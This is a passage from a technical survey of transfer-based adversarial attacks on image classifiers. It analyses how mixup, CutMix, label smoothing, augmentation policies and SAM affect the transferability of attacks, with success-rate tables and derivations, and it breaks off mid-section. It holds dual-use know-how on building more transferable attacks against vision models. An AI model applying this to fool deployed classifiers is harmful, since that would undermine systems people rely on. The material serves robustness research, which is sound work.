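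| Surrogate training | Inception-v3 | Average of 3 normal targets | Average of 6 defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 72.9 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 77.8 | 70.8 | 44.9 |
| CutMix | 74.0 | 66.1 | 44.9 |

All three methods lowered the rate against all nine targets. Cutout's reductions were as small as 0.5 points on individual targets and would mean little without this consistency. Mixup lowered the rate more than twice as much against the defended targets as against the normal ones, while CutMix lowered it by about eight points against both groups.

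Mixup and CutMix reduced transferability far more on ImageNette than on ImageNet. At 16/255, adversarial examples from Zhang and colleagues' baseline ImageNette surrogate fooled DenseNet121 81.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Yang, Xiao and Yu measured against Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Strong mixup lowered the ImageNette rate by 52.2 points and strong CutMix by 63.1. The corresponding drops on ImageNet were 3.9 and 7.7 points. Since the budgets and baseline rates match, neither can explain the difference.

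Weaker augmentation can't explain the disagreement between the two studies either, at least for mixup and CutMix. Yang, Xiao and Yu mixed every training image and drew λ uniformly from 0 to 1, which is slightly more mixing than in the strongest setting of Zhang and colleagues. Even weak mixup, applied to one image in ten, lowered transferability by 28.1 points on ImageNette. The two studies agree fairly well on Cutout. Yang, Xiao and Yu masked a quarter of the image, which lowered transferability to Inception-v3 by 2.2 points. On ImageNette, against DenseNet121 at the same perturbation budget, masks of up to 13% of the image lowered it by 1.6 points and masks of up to 51% by 6.4.

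The difference in attacks is a more promising explanation. Zhang and colleagues used plain PGD, whereas Yang, Xiao and Yu used an attack that adds momentum, randomly transforms the image and blurs the gradient with a 7-by-7 filter. These steps may remove some detail specific to one surrogate, which would help most where the surrogate's gradient is least like the target's.

Zhang and colleagues' check with AutoAttack lends this some support. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the baseline's rate against ResNet50 from 92.8% to 83.2%, but raised the rate for strong mixup from 49.9% to 64.1% and for strong CutMix from 29.4% to 44.4%. The loss from strong mixup therefore shrank from 42.9 points to 19.1. Other attacks can evidently produce more transferable examples than PGD from the mixup and CutMix surrogates, although the order of the methods stays the same.

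The data and training also differ. Yang, Xiao and Yu trained on a thousand classes, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on ten. Mixup may change an ImageNet model less. In Zhang, Cisse and colleagues' experiments, mixup with α = 0.2 reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet error only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes, but from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. They also found that large values of α led to underfitting on ImageNet. An evenly distributed λ corresponds to α = 1, which is well above the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that worked for them. The ImageNet surrogates of Yang, Xiao and Yu may therefore have lost transferability without gaining any accuracy.

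Neither study attacked the same augmented surrogates with both plain PGD and the stronger combination, so their results cannot separate these causes.

### The shifted-data hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the change in the surrogate's training data. They hypothesize that if this data differs enough from the target's, the surrogate's gradient similarity to the target will probably be lower than if both had been trained on the same ordinary data. They first proposed this for adversarial training, then used mixup, CutMix and Cutout to test it more broadly. They offer no proof, and in June 2026 *The Scissors Effect* still described their account of adversarial training as a conjecture.

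Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis. Between a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target with standard training, the average cosine was:

| Surrogate training | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 82° |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 84° |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 88° |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 88° |

These small differences in angle matter for transfer. The gradient of a mixup or CutMix surrogate has about a quarter of the baseline's cosine with the target's gradient, so a small step along it raises the target's loss by only about a quarter as much. An attacker would need roughly four times the budget to compensate. The transfer rates are consistent with this rough estimate. Against VGG16, strong mixup reached 49.1% and strong CutMix 28.6% at 16/255, while the baseline reached 42.3% at 4/255.

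In 2017, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found a hint of the same mismatch in the opposite direction. They crafted adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-101. Another standard ResNet-101 misclassified 57.3% of them, but one trained with mixup misclassified only 40.9%. The mixup model was still easy to fool with full access to it, as the same iterative attack then gave an error of 99.6%. Gradient similarity is the same in both directions, so low similarity could explain poor transfer both to and from a mixup model.

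#### Labels or images

Cutout changes only the images, whereas mixup and CutMix also change the labels. Of the three, Cutout lowered gradient similarity the least on CIFAR-10, and it had hardly any effect on ImageNette. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ImageNette surrogate was less affected because it was pretrained and had already learned from unmasked images. Label smoothing, which changes only the labels, also reduced similarity sharply. They infer from these results that shifted labels do more harm than shifted images.

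The share of altered images does not by itself explain the loss of transferability. Weak mixup leaves 90% of the images and labels untouched but lowered transferability to ResNet50 by 22.8 points, while strong Cutout hides part of nearly every image and lowered it by only 16.0.

Yang, Xiao and Yu provide more direct evidence. They kept the CutMix images but used labels from a standard ResNet18, and the rate against Inception-v3 rose to 92.4%, compared with 74.0% for ordinary CutMix labels and 81.7% for standard training. This makes it hard to attribute CutMix's lower transferability to the pasted images themselves. The hypothesis is also too broad, because a surrogate can learn from heavily altered images and still transfer better than the baseline.

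Ordinary CutMix labels may harm transferability because they often describe the image badly. They depend only on area, so if a patch of grass from the edge of a cat photograph fills a quarter of the image, the label is still 25% cat. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet18 was nearly certain of a single class for roughly 60% of CutMix images, although the CutMix labels were spread evenly between 100% one class and a 50/50 split. A surrogate that fits these labels has learned to respond to the same pixels differently than a standard target does.

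Yang, Xiao and Yu blame the labels for another reason: a CutMix label includes only two classes and omits any resemblance to the other classes. This can't explain why CutMix does worse than standard training, since an ordinary label includes only one class and omits even more.

A shift in the data need not make the surrogate worse at classifying ordinary images. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a data set on which mixup fails to minimize the error on the original images, but proves that it succeeds under mild conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, even the strong CutMix surrogate had a training accuracy of 99.99%. Two networks can give almost every image the same label and still differ in which small changes to an image would alter its label. Standard training fixes the output at each training image but does little to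 constrain the slope around it, while mixup also specifies how the output should change between that image and others. This could change the direction of the input gradient without reducing accuracy.

#### What similarity leaves unexplained

Mixup and CutMix have nearly identical cosines with VGG16, but mixup's transfer rates against it are much higher. At 8/255, the rates were 49.1% for weak mixup and 37.6% for weak CutMix, and 27.6% for strong mixup and 15.7% for strong CutMix. Something other than average similarity must contribute to the difference.

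On CIFAR-10, all three methods mostly made the surrogates less smooth, though not steadily as the strength increased. The drop in transfer there could therefore come partly from lower smoothness and partly from lower similarity. On ImageNette, measured smoothness varied widely between random seeds and showed no clear trend, yet mixup and CutMix still reduced transfer severely. This favours lower similarity as the main cause, at least on ImageNette.

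Mixup reduces smoothness even though its purpose is to make predictions change evenly. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found smaller gradients in their mixup model, but they measured them at points between training images. A model can have small gradients there and still have a sharply curved loss at the images themselves.

The hypothesis is also imprecise. It applies when D and D′ are "far enough" apart, but Zhang and colleagues neither define nor measure a distance, so if an augmentation leaves similarity unchanged, one can always say that the shift was too small. For example, adversarial training with small perturbations lowered the average cosine with VGG16 by only 0.002.

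Comparing mixup and CutMix with Cutout also cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the images, because the methods differ in both. A cleaner experiment would train one surrogate on blended images with mixed labels and another on the same images with only the dominant image's label, then compare their gradients and transfer rates. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained both kinds of model in 2017, but compared only their accuracy.

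## Strong augmentation policies and training with noise

Mixup, CutMix and Cutout each make one kind of change to an image. An augmentation policy draws on a dozen or more kinds, such as rotation, shearing, colour shifts and increased contrast, and sets how often and how strongly training applies them. The training recipes for many public ImageNet classifiers combine such a policy with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing.

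### From AutoAugment to stacked recipes

AutoAugment (2018) searches automatically for an augmentation policy. A small recurrent network proposes pairs of operations, each with a probability and a strength. The search trains a classifier with each proposal and rewards the network according to the classifier's validation accuracy. The search produces a fixed list of pairs, and training applies a randomly chosen pair to each image.

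RandAugment, from 2019, removes the compute-intensive search and has only two parameters to choose, N and M. During training, it applies N operations picked at random from a list of 14, one after another, all at strength M. AugMix, from the same year, is designed for robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise. It sends an image through three short chains of random operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends the average with the original. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and for two such blends.

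All three leave the label unchanged. If shifted labels harm gradient similarity more than shifted images do, as Zhang and colleagues infer, a policy on its own should reduce a surrogate's transferability less than mixup or CutMix does. But modern recipes rarely use a policy on its own. PyTorch's torchvision, for instance, offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights. The older set was trained with little more than random crops and flips and has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.1%. The newer set was trained with the one-operation policy TrivialAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing, label smoothing and several times as many passes over the data, and it reaches 80.9%.

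### The same operations during the attack

An attacker can also alter images while crafting the adversarial example. This use is easy to confuse with augmentation in training because the operations have the same names, but it leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. At each step, the attacker makes *m* altered copies of the current image and averages their gradients:

$$\bar g_t=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(D_i(x_t)),y)$$

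Here $D_i$ is the *i*-th random alteration. The attacker backpropagates through the alteration to the pixels of $x_t$, but submits the final image without any random alteration. The aim is to find a perturbation that works on many versions of the image and so depends less on the details of one surrogate.

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows how much this can help. They attacked a ResNet-50 with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, and then added one operation at a time. The success rates, in percent, were:

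| Operation during the attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Masking blocks | 64.3 | 41.9 | 17.0 |
| Resizing and padding | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Scaling pixel values | 70.2 | 52.1 | 24.5 |
| Scaling and mixing in other images (Admix) | 79.9 | 67.7 | 32.5 |

Mixing images therefore has opposite effects on transfer during an attack and during training. Admix beat scaling alone by 8 to 16 points, but mixup during training lowered transfer against every target in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. One likely reason is that Admix adds only a faint copy of the other image and keeps the original label, so the surrogate still computes a gradient for the right class, while mixup trains the network to produce different outputs.

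*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) tested 46 operations that earlier transfer attacks had not used. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, the baseline attack, which already resized, scaled and shifted the image, fooled the other ImageNet models 81.8% of the time on average. Adding a greyscale copy raised this to 87.0%, the largest gain among the ten operations tested individually. AutoAugment raised it to only 82.9%, even though its designers tuned it to improve training.

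Adding further operations usually helped too. In tests of all 128 combinations of seven options, adding one almost always raised the transfer rate or left it unchanged. The exceptions were sharpening and repainting the image in another style. A search over all the operations selected a combination of 33. Across several surrogates, adversarial examples made with it fooled normally trained targets 92.6% of the time and adversarially trained ones 91.8%, while the best rates among four earlier attacks were 85.0% and 82.5%.

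Adding CutMix to the starting attack cut the average from 81.8% to 54.0%. Missing pixels probably don't explain the drop, since Cutout also hides part of the image and raised the average to 84.1%. The pasted patch may instead add a second object that dominates the gradient. *The Scissors Effect* reports that resizing can also hurt transfer.

### Why averaging over noise smooths a gradient

Adding random noise is the one alteration with a simple proof that averaging makes the gradient change more slowly. Suppose the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise *z* with standard deviation *s* to every pixel value, and averages the gradient over all possible draws. Write *g* for the ordinary input gradient and $\varphi_s$ for the density of the noise. The averaged gradient is

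$$\hat g(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[g(x+z)\right]=\int g(t)\,\varphi_s(t-x)\,dt$$

In the integral, *x* appears only inside the density. Moving the image slightly changes the weights of the average but not the gradients being averaged, so $\hat g$ changes gradually even where *g* jumps. In the direction of a unit vector *u*, its rate of change is

$$\partial_u\hat g(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[g(x+z)\,\frac{u\cdot z}{s^2}\right]$$

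If *g* is never longer than B, this rate is at most B times the average size of *u*·*z*, divided by *s*². Since *u*·*z* is a normal variable with standard deviation *s*, its average size is *s*√(2/π). The limit is therefore

$$\|\partial_u\hat g(x)\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{B}{s}\approx\frac{0.8\,B}{s}$$

and doubling the noise halves it. Yun and colleagues give this argument, although their theorem has *s*² in the denominator where their own integral gives *s*. The result holds even for networks with ReLU units, which have no finite smoothness constant β.

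At realistic noise levels the limit is very loose. With *s* = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 25B per unit of distance. A perturbation at the 8/255 budget can have a length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so the limit allows the averaged gradient to change by 44B over that distance, but two vectors no longer than B can never differ by more than 2B. The limit would fall below 2B over that distance only if *s* were near 0.7, and that much noise would obscure the image.

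The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but no useful prediction of its size. Yun and colleagues report that their augmentations made gradient estimates smoother in practice, but their proof covers only noise added to the pixels, not greyscale, their best single operation.

### Whether training on noisy images does the same

Training on noisy copies of each image lowers the noise-averaged loss. The proof above applies to that averaged loss for any network, even one trained without noise, but it gives no bound for the unaveraged loss that plain PGD maximizes.

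A Taylor expansion provides a weaker link. For small noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[L(f(x+z),y)\right]\approx L(f(x),y)+\frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian. The first-order term vanishes because the noise averages zero. Training on noise thus penalizes total curvature at the training images. In a ReLU network, away from the jumps in slope, the curvature comes only from the cross-entropy, and no eigenvalue is negative. A small sum then guarantees a small dominant eigenvalue, which means a smoother surrogate.

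The noise penalty is weak compared with that of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues use a similar expansion to argue that adversarial perturbations of length *r* add a penalty of *r*²/2 times the dominant eigenvalue, if each training image is at a local minimum of the loss. Noise of the same length adds *r*²/2 times the average eigenvalue. With ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues can differ from zero, so the average is at most 1/341 of the dominant one. The noise would have to be at least 18 times as long as the adversarial perturbations to match their penalty. The expansion is reliable only for much shorter noise, so noise strong enough to matter could have effects that the expansion doesn't predict.

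Adding noise to images also shifts the training data, which should reduce gradient similarity somewhat if Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis is right. The labels stay correct, so the reduction might be closer to Cutout's than to mixup's. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues trained a surrogate on Gaussian noise, so their results don't show whether the gain in smoothness would outweigh the reduction in similarity.

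An attacker can get a smoother gradient without retraining the surrogate by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Training the surrogate on noise might still make that averaging more effective. A standard surrogate stops recognizing images under heavy noise, so its gradients on them are presumably unhelpful, whereas a surrogate trained on noise would tolerate more.

### Vision transformers with and without strong augmentation

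Vision transformers usually need large-scale pretraining and strong augmentation to reach high accuracy, and their adversarial examples tend to transfer worse than those of convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training recipe may be responsible, while another explanation is that existing attacks are too weak to exploit these transformers.

They compared public ImageNet models in pairs with the same architecture. By their account, the standard model in each pair was pretrained on a large data set and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with mixup and RandAugment. The other was trained from scratch with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks weights whose loss stays low when they are slightly disturbed. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and six convolutional targets, some of them adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy and the average success rate over the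 six targets, in percent:

| Surrogate | Accuracy | PGD | Momentum and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2 | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7 | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7 | 55.0 | 73.3 |

With PGD, the SAM models did better against every target, by 10.9 to 32.3 points. Lower accuracy alone is unlikely to explain this, because the standard ViT-B/32 and the SAM-trained ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate but their average rates differ by 21 points. However, these two models also use different patch sizes.

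The comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation, because the models in each pair also differ in pretraining data and optimizer. SAM could account for the whole gap. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the use of SAM on CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet18's success rate against ResNet50 from 79.9% to 97.5% at 8/255. The pretraining data could also matter, since the targets may not have been trained on the same images. Separating these causes would take at least four models of one architecture, with and without SAM and with and without RandAugment, all trained from scratch on ImageNet.

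The last column also gives some support to the rival explanation. Momentum and random resizing raised the standard ViT-B/16 from 38.9% to 66.9%, above the SAM version's 60.6% under plain PGD. A stronger attack can therefore recover much of the transferability lost by using a poor surrogate. With the stronger attack, the recipes still differed by 21 points for ViT-B/16, but the gap for ViT-B/32 shrank from 16 points to 7.

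### ResNet-50s from different recipes

Comparing many models with one architecture gives a better idea of how much the recipe matters. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how often pairs of ImageNet models fool each other. For each pair, they took images that both models classify correctly, attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, and averaged the success rates in the two directions. They report the mean logarithm of this rate, which converts back to the following typical percentages:

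| Models compared | Typical transfer rate |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different random seeds | 69 |
| ResNet-50s with different learning rates, schedules and weight decay | 57 |
| ResNet-50s from different training recipes | 26 |
| 69 different architectures | 15 |

The third row covers 22 public models. One uses PyTorch's standard training, five use Cutout, CutMix, mixup or a variant of these, and ten come from a set of optimized recipes. Changing the recipe cut transfer between networks of identical design by more than half. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, the rate fell similarly, from 67% with different seeds to 31% with different recipes. An attacker who correctly guesses the target's architecture but not its recipe may gain much less than expected.

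These figures measure how much training recipes make models differ, but not which recipe produces the best surrogate. Because Hwang and colleagues average transfer in both directions, a model whose adversarial examples transfer well but which resists attacks from others can get the same score as a model whose examples transfer poorly but which is easily fooled by others. The recipes also differ in more than augmentation, since two of the 22 models were trained on about a billion extra images.

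A more direct test would be to craft adversarial examples on each of the two torchvision ResNet-50s with the same attack and compare their success against the same targets. This would still measure the effect of the whole training recipe, including label smoothing and longer training. Isolating the effect of the augmentation policy would require training the network with and without TrivialAugment, keeping everything else the same.

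## Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Unlike mixup and CutMix, label smoothing changes only a training image's label. It rarely lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that label smoothing makes a surrogate smoother but sharply reduces the transferability of its adversarial examples. Logit squeezing is a related method that leaves labels unchanged and penalizes large logits, or class scores.

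### How the two methods limit confidence

For *m* classes with correct class *t*, Zhang and colleagues use the label

$$\tilde y_t=1-p,\qquad \tilde y_i=\frac{p}{m-1}\quad (i\ne t)$$

With ten classes and p = 0.1, their weakest setting, the correct class gets 0.9 and each wrong class 0.011. Their strongest setting, p = 0.5, gives 0.5 and 0.056. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use a slightly different scale:

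$$\tilde y=y-\alpha\left(y-\frac1m\right)$$

This formula returns part of the removed probability to the correct class, so α = 0.1 leaves it with 0.91.

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score rises above the others, so training keeps widening the gap. With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label, which puts the correct score ln 81, or 4.4, above each wrong one at p = 0.1 and 2.2 above at p = 0.5. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports this narrowing in CIFAR-10 networks, where the scores ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing but only from −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1.

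Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced logit squeezing as a defence against adversarial examples. In the notation of Shafahi and colleagues, training minimizes

$$\sum_k L(\theta,X_k,Y_k)+\beta\,\|z(X_k)\|_F$$

where $X_k$ is a batch of images, $Y_k$ their labels, θ the model's weights and β the strength of the penalty. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared class scores in the batch.

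Squeezing and smoothing are closer than they look. For a single image with predicted probabilities *s*, label *y*, scores *z* and a penalty of weight *c*, the total loss is lowest where

$$s-y+c\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_2}=0$$

so the vector *s* − *y* has length *c*. Both parts of the loss treat all wrong classes alike, and at the minimum their scores are equal. With ten classes, a weight of 0.105 therefore leads to the same prediction as smoothing with p = 0.1, namely 90% for the correct class and the rest spread evenly. Above a weight of 0.95, the best solution is to output zero for every class. This may be why strong squeezing can ruin a model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Shafahi and colleagues raised β from 5 to 10 in otherwise identical runs, and test accuracy collapsed from 99.2% to 12.9%.

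### The gradient at the class scores

PGD normally raises the cross-entropy for the ordinary label, whatever labels the surrogate was trained on. The derivative of that loss with respect to the score of class *i* is $s_i-y_i$. For example, two surrogates might classify a photograph of a cat. The first, with standard training, is 99.99% confident and, for illustration, puts 80% of the remaining probability on "dog". The second exactly fits a smoothed label with p = 0.1.

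| Derivative of the loss with respect to | Standard surrogate | Smoothed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | −0.0001 | −0.1 |
| Dog score | 0.00008 | 0.011 |
| Each of the other eight scores | 0.0000025 | 0.011 |

At this stage, the smoothed surrogate's gradient is about 800 times as long as the unsmoothed surrogate's, and smoothing has spread it evenly over the wrong classes.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) states the opposite proposition, that label smoothing weakens the gradient at the class scores and so suppresses the gradients an attacker needs. The proof compares the derivatives for the ordinary and smoothed labels at the same scores, which for the correct class are $s_t-1$ and $s_t-(1-p)$. With smoothing of p = 0.1, the second is smaller in size only while the model's confidence $s_t$ is below 95%. At 99.99% confidence, the derivatives are −0.0001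 for the ordinary label and 0.0999 for the smoothed one, which is much larger. The proposition also concerns the gradient that updates the weights in training, whereas an attack on the finished model uses the ordinary label.

### What a weaker gradient could mean for PGD

The attack needs the gradient at the pixels, which combines the derivatives above with the slopes of the scores:

$$\nabla_x L=(1-s_t)\left(\sum_{i\ne t}w_i\,\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_t\right),\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i}{1-s_t}$$

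The factor $1-s_t$ scales every pixel's entry equally, and PGD keeps only the signs, so the step is the same whether the factor is 0.1 or 0.0001. It is also the same if training shrinks all the slopes by a common factor. Overall size can matter only through rounding: if a surrogate is so confident that the computer stores its probability as exactly 1, the correct class's derivative becomes zero. This is a risk for standard surrogates but not for smoothed ones.

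The weights $w_i$ matter because they change the direction of the step. In the cat example, the standard surrogate's first step mostly makes the image more like a dog and less like a cat. The smoothed surrogate's step moves away from "cat" and towards all nine other classes equally, and their slopes may partly cancel. If several models most easily misclassify cats as dogs, the smoothed surrogate has lost a direction that would have worked on all of them.

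Yang, Xiao and Yu argue that ordinary labels harm transfer by making surrogates overconfident. Label smoothing removes the overconfidence, so by their argument alone it should improve transfer. They instead propose soft labels from a trained network, which also preserve the differences between wrong classes.

Weakening can also affect one part of the gradient more than another. Suppose a surrogate's gradient consists of a part of length 3 that it shares with the target and a perpendicular part of length 20 that it doesn't share. Its cosine with the shared direction is then 0.15. Halving both parts leaves the cosine unchanged, but reducing only the shared part to 1 lowers it to 0.05. The measured drop was similar on CIFAR-10, where label smoothing lowered the surrogate's average cosine with the standard VGG16 target from 0.141 to 0.047.

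### Transfer from smoothed surrogates

The table gives accuracy and transfer success rates under PGD, in percent. The target is ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 for ImageNette.

| Data set | Surrogate training | Accuracy | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.4 | 54.3 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weak smoothing | 94.8 | 33.4 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 9.9 |
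| CIFAR-10 | Strong smoothing | 94.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 | 65.3 | 13.5 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.7 | 17.5 | 42.7 | 81.4 | 19.6 |
| ImageNette | Weak smoothing | 97.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 35.5 | 2.5 |
| ImageNette | Strong smoothing | 98.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 23.1 | 1.9 |

Weak smoothing moves only a tenth of the label's probability, yet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it lowered untargeted success rates by 26.6 to 32.5 points across the four targets. Targeted success rates fell proportionally more, as they did with mixup and CutMix. Against ResNet50, the weakly smoothed surrogate had 59% of the baseline's untargeted rate but only 25% of its targeted rate. On ImageNette, strong smoothing produced the most accurate surrogate in the study and nearly the worst transfer.

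On CIFAR-10, weak smoothing did slightly better than strong smoothing against all four targets at 4/255, but strong smoothing did better against all four at 8/255 and 16/255. This would be expected if strong smoothing gives up some gradient similarity for smoothness, since smoothness should matter more at larger budgets. However, the differences are only a few points, and on ImageNette strong smoothing did worse at every budget.

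Stronger smoothing steadily improved measured smoothness on both data sets, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to smaller gradients during training. The improvement isn't guaranteed, because smoothing also lowers the model's confidence, which can increase the loss's curvature. In a ReLU network, the curvature at an image grows with the square of the scores' slopes. It also depends on the predicted probabilities, through a factor proportional to $s_t(1-s_t)$ when the wrong classes are equally likely. That factor is about 900 times as large at 90% confidence as at 99.99%, so if smoothing lowers confidence from 99.99% to 90% at an image, it reduces the curvature there only if the slopes become at least 30 times smaller.

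Alternatively, the standard surrogate's average curvature may come mostly from a few images that it classifies with low confidence, where the factor is largest. Label smoothing could then lower the average curvature while making the loss more curved at most images, and the lower average would do little for transfer. Zhang and colleagues report only averages, which fit either explanation.

### PGD compared with AutoAttack

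As with mixup and CutMix, part of the loss in transferability could come from PGD searching the surrogate badly. Running AutoAttack on the surrogate is one way to test this. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against ResNet50, Zhang and colleagues measured transfer success rates under AutoAttack of 62.9% for the standard surrogate, 54.3% for weak smoothing and 51.1% for strong smoothing. Weak smoothing lowered the rate by 8.6 points, far less than the 32.4-point drop under PGD. The error bars are 7.9 points for the standard surrogate and 9.4 for the weakly smoothed one, so this result alone doesn't establish any difference. The rate fell on all four targets with weak smoothing, by 4.8 to 11.1 points, but the same few surrogates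 produced all four results, so they aren't independent.

The narrower gap under AutoAttack is weaker evidence that PGD failed on the smoothed surrogate than it first seems. Of the 23.8 points by which the gap shrank, 17.0 come from a lower transfer rate for the standard surrogate and only 6.8 from a higher rate for the smoothed one. AutoAttack tries to make the surrogate itself err and often searches for longer than PGD, so its perturbations may fit the surrogate more closely and transfer less well. It also seems to leave unchanged any image that the surrogate already mislabels, which would explain why no AutoAttack rate on CIFAR-10 exceeds 94.9% while PGD reaches 100.0%. When the better attack is used for each surrogate, the transfer rate is still 79.9% with standard training and 54.3% with weak smoothing.

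VGG16 was a target on both data sets, which allows a comparison across budgets. The rates are again in percent:

| Data set | Budget | Standard, PGD | Standard, AutoAttack | Weak smoothing, PGD | Weak smoothing, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 42.3 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.4 | 54.5 | 44.8 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 90.6 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 76.9 |
| ImageNette | 4/255 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
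| ImageNette | 8/255 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| ImageNette | 16/255 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 27.6 | 24.8 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack did not improve the smoothed surrogate's transfer rate over PGD at the smallest budget but raised it by 13.9 points at the largest. PGD may well be using large budgets inefficiently there. On ImageNette, AutoAttack slightly lowered the smoothed surrogate's rate at every budget, and the gap to standard training stayed about as wide as under PGD. Any weakness in PGD on the CIFAR-10 surrogates therefore doesn't explain the loss of transferability on ImageNette.

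### Does smoothing mask the gradient?

A model masks its gradient if adversarial examples exist close to an image but the gradient there does not lead to them. The model then looks robust under gradient attacks. Restarting the attack from other points can expose this, as can testing the model on adversarial examples from a different model.

Fu and colleagues ran these tests on a CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-34-10, with extreme smoothing: the label gave 0.19 to the correct class and 0.09 to each other class. For comparison they attacked a network with adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy that remained at 8/255, in percent:

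| Attack | Smoothed network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| PGD on score differences, 20 steps | 74.1 | 50.7 |
| Same, 18 restarts with varying wrong classes | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| PGD with automatic step size | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| PGD with 20 varied starting points | 0.2 | 49.1 |
| PGD examples from a standard network | 8.2 | 85.2 |

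The smoothed network's apparent robustness is almost entirely illusory. PGD on its own gradient fooled it about a quarter of the time, while adversarial examples from a standard network fooled it about nine times in ten. Its gradient at the original image is evidently a poor guide even for attacking the network itself.

This masking is much stronger than anything Zhang and colleagues' surrogates are likely to show. In Fu and colleagues' tests, resistance to PGD became marked only when the correct class's share of the label fell below about 0.73. Weak smoothing, at 0.9, is well above that threshold, while strong smoothing, at 0.5, is below it. If masking caused the poor transfer, AutoAttack should help the strongly smoothed surrogate more, but it helped the weakly smoothed one more. Against ResNet50, switching from PGD to AutoAttack added 6.8 points for weak smoothing and 0.4 for strong smoothing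 at 8/255, and 16.2 and 6.9 points respectively at 16/255. The wide error bars limit what one can conclude, but these results don't support masking as the cause.

Other experiments show that smoothing doesn't always mask gradients. Shafahi and colleagues trained MNIST models at several smoothing strengths, and without Gaussian noise added to the training images, 40-step PGD reduced every model's accuracy to 0.00%. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and α = 0.2, accuracy under attack was 76.8%. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, much larger than the limit on CIFAR-10, which may have helped PGD escape areas where gradients were masked.

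Naseer and colleagues found a similar interaction with adversarial training. When they trained a ResNet18 on single-step adversarial examples from a distant random start, increasing the smoothing raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%. The effect largely disappeared when they trained with ten-step examples.

Measurements of gradient similarity suggest masking, or at least gradients that are mostly noise. If label smoothing turned all models' gradients in a new common direction, two smoothed models should have similar gradients, as two mixup models do. Zhang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.160 between the gradients of a mixup surrogate and a mixup target, but only 0.022 between those of a smoothed surrogate and a smoothed target. The hypothesis that a shift in the training data reduces similarity doesn't explain why two models with the same shift have such dissimilar gradients.

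Zhang and colleagues could test this directly by reporting how often PGD fools each smoothed surrogate itself, then repeating the transfer attack with restarts. A near-perfect success rate on the surrogate would rule out failed searches, but PGD could still be finding a direction that works only on that model.

#### Logit squeezing as a defence

The history of logit squeezing shows how easily masking can pass for robustness. Shafahi and colleagues estimate the per-pixel change needed to turn class *y* into class *j* as

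$$\epsilon\approx\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

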